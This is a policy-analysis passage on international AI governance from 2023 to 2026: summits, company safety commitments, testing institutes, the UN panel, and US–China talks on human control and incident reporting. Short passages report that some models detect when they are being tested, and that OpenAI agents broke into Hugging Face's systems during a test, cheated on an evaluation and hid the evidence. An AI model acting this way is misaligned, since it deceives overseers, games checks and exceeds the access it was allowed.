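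The nuclear pledge of November 2024 is the best candidate for a case in which a government first rejected a limit and then accepted it after learning something, but it doesn't qualify. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed the idea in 2021, and American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and security since 2019. The US government had already adopted the principle for itself in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so any change of position was China's. China had not stated the principle publicly before, but that doesn't show that its policy had been different.

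The May 2026 agreement to reopen official talks is a weaker candidate. The experts in the National Committee's group had asked for such talks in October 2025, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did so at Davos in January 2026. But Treasury Secretary Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and concern about Anthropic's Mythos model could have led to the same decision even if no experts had asked for it.

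There is less evidence that the Beijing red lines have influenced governments. Nineteen months after the scientists wrote them, the National Committee's group was still asking both governments to promote red lines.

Influence may also run the other way, with Chinese experts explaining their government's position but doing little to change it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that such experts' views are not official policy but help shape debate in China. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, wants the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but warns that China will not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. The warning is useful to American officials whether it reflects Cai's own judgement or the government's.

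The clearest sign of influence is in vocabulary. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists said Chinese AI law now contains the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The participants are anonymous, so the claim is hard to check. If it is right, an international group of scientists has given Chinese officials terms that their foreign counterparts also use. But the Safety Report came out of a summit of governments, not the unofficial dialogues.

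### Four summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

The British government started the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and got China, the United States and the European Union to sign the same text, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but they did not agree to any limits.

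| Summit | Who signed the main texts | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To study the risks of the most capable models together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | To work out, before the next summit, when a model's risks would be severe |
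| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States, Britain and China | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills and development |

Governments came closest to prevention at Seoul, where ministers said they would identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. A shared threshold could later have become part of a limit. The governments planned to develop proposals in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The French hosts had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and public-interest uses of AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government complained that the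 statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The United States and Britain signed again at Delhi, but the text required little of them. At Seoul, companies had said when they would stop developing a model. At Delhi, they instead offered to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Safety remained on the programme, and Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes an hour-long session in which Bengio identified AI agents, systems that act on their own for long periods, as a main new risk since the previous year.

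As the number of signatories grew, the promises about dangerous models weakened. One explanation is that each government chooses whether to sign, so a host who wants many signatures removes whatever would deter governments from signing. Another is that the newcomers had different priorities, since many governments have no large AI company to restrain and worry more about being left without the technology. If so, the promises weakened more because the summits took up these governments' priorities than because the summits failed to persuade them about safety.

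The United States and China have meanwhile built their own forums. The United States launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the initiative had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that no Western country had joined the organization, and described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They were also unsure what Pax Silica had to offer.

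Judged by what governments agreed to, the summit series stands at information exchange. The companies went further.

### The Seoul company commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the summits' main attempt at prevention. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit. The policy would set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how the company would test whether a model exceeded them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

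A company might decide, for instance, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would have to protect the model from theft and block dangerous answers before releasing it. If those safeguards failed, it would have to stop. This promise is a stated restraint by companies and does not bind governments.

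Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks but said regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The promise had three weaknesses from the start. Each company set its own thresholds, so it could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high. No one had the job of checking compliance. And a company that stopped alone would lose ground to competitors that carried on. Fear of the same outcome keeps states racing in an assurance game.

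Many companies were late or did not do everything they had promised. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, checked the promises when the deadline passed in February 2025. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), says that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. A company that published a thin policy a week late would fail this strict standard, as would one that published nothing.

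The record looked better by the end of the year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies had signed and that 12 companies, now including Meta and xAI, had published policies by December 2025. That is 60% of the 20 signatories, or 70% counting IBM and Samsung, which METR (2025) had earlier credited with similar documents. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not on the list. The absence of the Chinese companies weakens the commitments as a bridge between the two leading AI powers.

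The summit's contribution is harder to judge. Companies had begun to publish such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, but the summit probably spread the practice. In March 2025, METR examined nine policies that its first survey, in August 2024, had not covered. It looked for elements including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft and conditions for halting deployment.

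But a company's commitment to its policy is only seriously tested when a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards are not ready and a competitor is about to release something similar. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its word, because it runs most of the tests and decides what they mean. Companies can also rewrite their policies, so the commitment does not constrain them much. METR's December edition had to take account of several updates.

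Governments have since made parts of the promise compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks for something similar. METR's comparison of company policies refers to both. A voluntary promise at a summit can therefore make a legal duty easier to introduce, because legislators have a working model to copy and companies already do much of what the law requires. But these laws came from a state legislature and the EU, and governments have not made the Seoul promise an obligation to one another.

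Companies are still making voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments, signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. The following month, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that such commitments were not enough, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' appeal. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to poor engineering and does not see them as evidence of an existential threat to humanity.

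### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. It has lasted longer than most other summit products. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment on it but not veto it.

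The report warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Fattahi (2026), in a briefing also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology could be open to misuse, that AI agents had placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and that some models had learned to tell when someone was testing them. The last finding is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on tests, because a model that behaves better when tested could pass in both countries and still be dangerous in use.

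A shared assessment is most useful if both rivals accept it. On the Chinese side, Xiao and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy institute, both cite the report in arguing for cooperation on cyberattacks and biological risks. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a critical commentary, says that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while 30 countries and international organizations did back it.

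The report has still had some effect on rules within the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, California's requirements for reporting AI incidents drew partly on it. In this case, an exchange of information contributed to a duty to notify, although companies owe the notice to the state and not to another government. Between governments, the report has not led beyond the exchange of information.

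### Safety institutes and their joint tests

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other governments followed. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

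The network's main work has been a series of joint tests. For the pilot, members ran the same evaluations on one model and compared their results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that they used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how to make their tools work together. They recorded each step to see how differences in method affected the results. The published findings concern these methods more than the model's performance.

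The next exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. A government that relied on English-language results from abroad could therefore overestimate how safe a model would be for its own citizens. The testers also found that people still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers.

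In July 2025 the network published a test of AI agents. One group of institutes, led by Singapore, looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while another, led by Britain, looked at cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools, so small changes to the set-up can alter the outcome. The institutes again focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking models.

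The ten-attempt example shows why governments need this technical work before they can agree on a limit, and even friendly institutes found plenty of differences to reconcile. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not take part in the language or agent tests. The institutes have made their methods more compatible without involving either of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

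Testing also depends on access to models, which other governments can cut off. In 2026 the US government asked companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic then stopped the institute from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that the US government reversed its position in October after Britain's AI minister lobbied it.

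Britain is among America's closest allies, and it had one of the world's best-known testing institutes. If its access depended on American goodwill, a Chinese institute was unlikely to get better terms. The network has reached the level of information exchange. Its joint tests involved neither a duty to notify, which would require members to tell one another about certain test results, nor a restraint, which would require them to act on those results.

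### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to countries that had been treated as guests at the AI summits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and governments discuss it in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. According to Euronews (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let every member state take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity.

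Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, chair the panel. Its first assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, appeared on 1 July 2026 and gave much the same central warning as the International AI Safety Report: safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio leads both reports, so their agreement carries less weight than it would if they were led independently.

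The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs argued recommendations would politicize the panel's work on evidence. Omitting recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the findings, but it leaves others to turn the evidence into commitments.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. The US government sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

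The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, which help explain why the talks did not turn towards limits. Only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, who identified areas of "emerging convergence". Delegations do not negotiate or sign such a summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

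Some outside experts had hoped for more. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the first two sessions, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier models. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate, so it could outlast the forum meant to discuss its findings.

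The panel can work faster than the Dialogue. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The panel published an analysis on 21 September. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the panel concluded the agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them, which was to cheat on an evaluation, and had tried to hide the evidence. The panel also found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel defined "loss of control" as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Negotiators could use that definition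 in a future agreement.

On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres also noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could support verified restraint. The declaration as reported rules out no particular system or use, so it does not amount even to stated restraint. The panel and the Global Dialogue have both reached the stage of information exchange.

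## The United States–China government talks, 2023 to 2026

The US–China channel is the only major AI dialogue in which governments have accepted a restraint, so it is the best place to look for talks that lead to preventive measures. The evidence is limited, though. From November 2023 to November 2026, the two countries' presidents met six times, but their officials held only two confirmed meetings on AI, and the second was part of a round of trade talks.

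### From Woodside to Lima

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. They did not set an agenda or a date for the talks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but their delegations were poorly matched. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team. Specialists want to know how the other side tests its models, but a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship has reason to raise whatever is straining it, which in 2024 included American limits on chip exports. In separate accounts published afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to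 American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made their pledge on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting. The pledge was the only restraint the two governments agreed on in the Biden years, and it seems to have come from nuclear diplomacy rather than the AI dialogue. Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks, and according to Asia Financial, observers did not believe that the officials in Geneva had discussed nuclear decisions at all.

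Xi also criticized American controls on chips and chipmaking tools at the Lima meeting. He said that "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, was not a policy for a major country. He still affirmed the nuclear pledge at the meeting, even though KIOS reported that Biden's team was urging its successors to keep the controls.

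### The lapse and the revival

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the pledge an important first step and expected some continuity under Trump, but the AI talks lapsed. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Before their Beijing summit seven months later, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that official AI talks would be the first of Trump's second term.

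The change of government in the United States can explain only part of the gap in the talks. The dialogue had no regular schedule, so it depended on each new president wanting it. But the Biden administration and Beijing had already let the rest of 2024 pass without a second round.

By early May 2026 both governments were considering official talks again. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would endanger either country if criminals or terrorists used it. Rivals can discuss a danger from third parties more easily than a danger from each other, because neither has to reveal its own plans or believe the other's account of them. Mitchell reported another motive, the worry that competition over AI was turning into an arms race.

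Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The public learned of the plan for an AI dialogue from Bessent. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed to it. The Standard noted that this confirmed Bessent's earlier remarks. The public also learned of the Shenzhen pledge from Bessent, so the confirmation is a useful precedent.

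### AI inside the trade talks

The first exchange under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi went to the White House. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the meeting as economic and trade talks and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. American officials, however, described the meeting as primarily about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

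Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, a series of talks then in its eighth round. This setting corrected the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva. The two delegations' leaders now had similar duties, enough rank to speak for their presidents, and other business that required them to keep meeting.

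It also put AI in the same negotiations as tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite, that technical specialists hold the talks and leave out trade disputes. Trade negotiators are used to asking what a concession is worth. If Chinese officials come to see a safety measure as something Washington wants, they have a reason to withhold it until Washington offers something in return, even if the measure would also protect China.

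### One summit, two texts

Trump ruled out limits on AI before the Washington summit began. "I want to leave it exactly where it is", he wrote on 24 September, adding that this was China's position too. At the White House that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not propose a limit either. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that he asked the two countries to draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other. His government objects to chip controls, so he was probably complaining about them as well as inviting cooperation.

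The two leaders also differ over who should make rules for AI. Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". A few days after the summit, Guo welcomed the talks with Washington but said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

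Each government published its own list of results. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
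| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both countries will use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two dates differ slightly. A mid-October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A late-November meeting would satisfy the Chinese text, and also the American one if "by November" means by the end of the month. A December meeting would satisfy neither.

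Three days before the summit, Bessent had said that the two sides would call their talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The change of name is harmless as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But once the incident channel opens, an official who wanted to avoid giving a warning could argue that a crude program that had shut down a power grid was not super intelligence.

The two texts are similar in substance and contain few commitments. Aalok Mehta of CSIS had told the Los Angeles Times to expect a hotline and a promise of more dialogue, which is about what the summit produced. An exchange of views is a form of information exchange, and a channel is only a form of contact until the two sides agree on what they must report through it. Neither text limits what anyone may build or use. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed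 forces are to conclude as soon as possible, but it is separate from the AI item.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks these results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still thinks the dialogue could be a confidence-building measure that helps both governments understand the risks. In the same report, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home.

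### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

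Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control. He had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September. The account contains nothing about military decisions.

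American accounts went further. Bessent described the military pledge on television the next day. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told journalists he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Nobody has published a list of the guardrails.

In eight weeks, Trump had gone from refusing limits on AI to announcing them. This is weak evidence for confidence-building, because little besides the timing suggests that the exchange with China led him to accept a limit. In September he had refused limits on the development of AI, whereas the pledge that Bessent described concerns its use by armed forces, so he may not have changed his mind at all. He also told the same journalists that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, self-interest is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than mistrust of China.

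### Was there a November round?

It is unclear whether the two governments held their next exchange by the date they had set. The Korea Times thought "by November" probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that summit counts as the exchange, the governments met their deadline.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, describes a separate round instead. It says that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade consultation mechanism, and that the September agreement called for a round in the fourth quarter. This fourth-quarter deadline is a third version, and the only one that a December meeting would satisfy.

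It is unconfirmed whether the officials met on 27 November. Chinese and American officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced those talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). No similar announcement is known for an AI round. Its absence is weak evidence that the officials postponed the round, although they may have met without publicity. A meeting is among the easiest commitments to keep and to check, so the uncertainty is a poor sign for harder commitments.

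### Chips for safety

China wants the most advanced AI chips, which the United States controls, and in exchange it could offer safety commitments that the United States wants. Washington is divided over whether to make this trade.

One argument for trading looser American chip controls for Chinese limits on AI is that Beijing has little reason to accept such limits while Washington also restricts its supply of chips. Both would slow China's AI development, and Washington would control one of them. Relaxing the controls would also be a credible sign of American good faith, because it would help China in the AI race.

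One argument against trading chips for a safety promise is that the seller cannot take back a chip after delivery, while a government can later drop its promise. A change of president alone left the Geneva talks without a successor for more than a year. More chips would also speed up the development that the promise was supposed to make safer. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that, at the time of the Washington summit, Democrats warned Trump against loosening the restrictions.

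The value of the concession is uncertain too. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Reuters report that Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten major buyers shortly after the Beijing summit in May. By November, Bessent said, Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, Beijing would not accept much in return for access to the H200, and Washington would have to offer a better chip to have real bargaining power.

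Washington tightened the controls while it pursued the dialogue. He Lifeng expressed serious concern about recent American restrictions in a call with Bessent on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Bessent's department wrote that rule with the National Security Council, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. American officials can see the safety talks and the chip controls as separate policies, but Chinese officials may see them as one, because Bessent is offering cooperation on safety while his staff help cut off computing power.

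The talks continued after the new rule, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen three days later. Xi had also affirmed the Lima pledge without any easing of chip controls. These two cases support McGuire's view that tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety, but only for commitments that required little of China. Beijing has not yet said what it would want in return for a limit on training or releasing models.

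### Why a limit can look like a trap

China's attitude to nuclear arms talks suggests how its officials may see limits on AI. Asia Financial reported in 2024 that the US Defense Department estimated China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A freeze keeps the trailing side behind, and in this case it would have preserved an American advantage of about three and a half to one.

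The same problem arises in AI. Suppose that American companies have 100 units of computing power for training models and Chinese companies have 40. If both governments freeze their totals, the gap becomes permanent. If they instead agree on a common ceiling of 100, American companies must stop adding computing power while Chinese companies catch up. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", so Washington would reject the ceiling, and Beijing would have good reason to reject the freeze. A compromise, such as limits of 100 for American companies and 70 for Chinese companies, is possible in theory, but each government would have to give up an aim that it has stated publicly or can hardly abandon.

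McGuire thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. Both may be right, in which case the United States will become less willing to talk as China gets closer.

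A limit on how governments use AI avoids the problem, at least in principle, because it leaves the gap in computing power unchanged. That may be why both restraints the presidents have discussed concern use. Bessent made this point when he said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". But armed forces also compete on speed. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. A strict rule on human decisions would reduce that speed, so a pledge that has no effect on the competition is probably a loose one.

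### Testing the two human-control pledges

To test whether the Lima pledge and the Shenzhen understanding count as preventive measures, the table puts the same four questions to both.

| Question | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Using nuclear weapons without human control of the decision | Autonomous "major military actions", or more, depending on Bessent's wording |
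| Whom does it bind? | Both governments, politically | Both governments, if Beijing shares Bessent's account |
| Does a text exist? | Two matching summaries, but no joint document | None |
| What would break it? | An AI system that ordered a nuclear strike by itself | Unsettled |

The Lima pledge does fairly well because it forbids something definite and both governments put it in writing. The White House summary also mentions developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but this forbids nothing, because every government believes it is already prudent. The pledge is weaker on whom it binds, because it appears in summaries of a conversation with a president who left office two months later, and the summaries do not specify whether it would still apply after he left.

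The Shenzhen understanding could settle that question. A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so if Trump and Xi agreed to what Bessent described, they also renewed the Lima pledge. But China is not known to have confirmed or denied his account. In May, by contrast, Guo backed up Bessent's remarks about the AI dialogue within days of the summit. Xi's line in the Shenzhen summary is compatible with a military pledge, but he had said much the same thing in September, when no one claimed there was such a pledge.

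The silence may have an innocent explanation. Chinese officials may regard the pledge as part of Xi's general principle, or they may want to settle the wording before they publish it. Xi may also have stated only the principle, and the Americans may have taken it as a commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents did not discuss a specific definition of superintelligence, which leaves room for such a misunderstanding.

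Bessent's own words point in more than one direction. In the interview, which The Straits Times covered, he described the agreement in three ways:

- The broadest version is that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- A narrower version is that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- The narrowest is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

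The first version covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of route. The second leaves out minor actions. The third applies only to the start of an operation and would allow machines to make every decision after that.

"Involved" is a weak word. If a system proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has 12 seconds for each. A human is involved in every strike, but in practice the machine chooses the targets. Liao similarly warns that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

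The pledge is harder to take seriously because no programme is publicly known that either government would have to cancel to comply with it. In June the White House issued a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems controllable, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Both plans can go ahead under the narrowest version of the pledge. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly would put human responsibility for military AI into American law, but Congress has not passed them.

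### A weapon switched on hours earlier

The three versions lead to different conclusions in cases that could easily occur. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles, with an automatic mode because the crew may have only seconds to react. Suppose one of these guns uses AI to identify its targets, and an American officer switches on the automatic mode at ten in the evening during a tense patrol. At two in the morning, the system mistakes a Chinese patrol aircraft for a missile and shoots it down without anyone approving the shot, killing the people on board.

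China could call this a breach of the broadest version, because the system fired without a human taking part in the decision. The United States could answer that the officer was involved, since the gun would not have fired if he had left the automatic mode off.

Under the second version, the argument would be about what "major" means. The system clearly acted autonomously, but one burst from a defensive gun is a small action by military standards, even though its consequences would be large. The United States kept the pledge if the officials define "major" by the size of the action, but broke it if they define it by the possible consequences. In that case, nobody could have known at ten o'clock that the pledge would apply.

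The narrowest version gives the United States its best defence, because humans launched the patrol and switched on the gun, so no operation began without a human.

The time between the human's decision and the shot also matters. Most people would say the officer had decided to shoot if he had switched the gun on three seconds before it fired, with the aircraft on his screen, but hardly anyone would say that of someone who had switched it on six months earlier and then gone home. Four hours is in between, and the answer also depends on whether the officer was still watching and could have stopped the gun. A usable text would have to specify how long an authorization lasts, what targets it covers and whether a human must be able to intervene. Both governments would then have to examine closely the weapons they rely on to protect their own crews, which may be one reason to keep the pledge vague.

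Similarly, a president might switch on a system that launches nuclear missiles by itself if its sensors detect an attack, and then claim that a human had made the decision in advance. That claim would be harder to defend under the Lima pledge, which requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a person who switches on the system hours beforehand does not control whether it launches later. Lima covers far fewer decisions than Shenzhen, but it is the stronger restraint because its wording leaves less room for such excuses and both governments have published it.

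## Channels for reporting AI incidents between governments

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant to carry prompt messages about whether an incident was deliberate. If an American ship's gun shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. They might learn this from such a message, but not from a pledge about human control.

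A duty to report AI incidents to other governments is partly a confidence-building measure and partly a preventive one. It requires a government to disclose incidents but leaves it free to build and use AI. It can also prevent harm directly by keeping other governments from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Suppose that AI systems in one country cause 100 serious intrusions in another, 60 of them accidents and 40 of them attacks. Without a reporting channel, the victim has to assume a 40% chance that any given intrusion is an attack. Now suppose there is a channel, and the country responsible uses it to promptly report 90% of the accidents and to pass off 10% of the attacks as accidents. The victim receives 58 notices, 54 true and 4 false. An intrusion with a notice has about a 7% chance of being an attack, while one without a notice has about an 86% chance (36 of 42).

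A channel that works well therefore makes silence look more suspicious, even when a government is silent only because nobody has noticed the accident. The benefit also depends on how often attackers lie. If they reported half of their attacks as accidents, 27% of the intrusions reported as accidents would be attacks. A notice is more convincing if the other side can check it, as with the Helsinki notices of military exercises.

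### The channel agreed in September 2026

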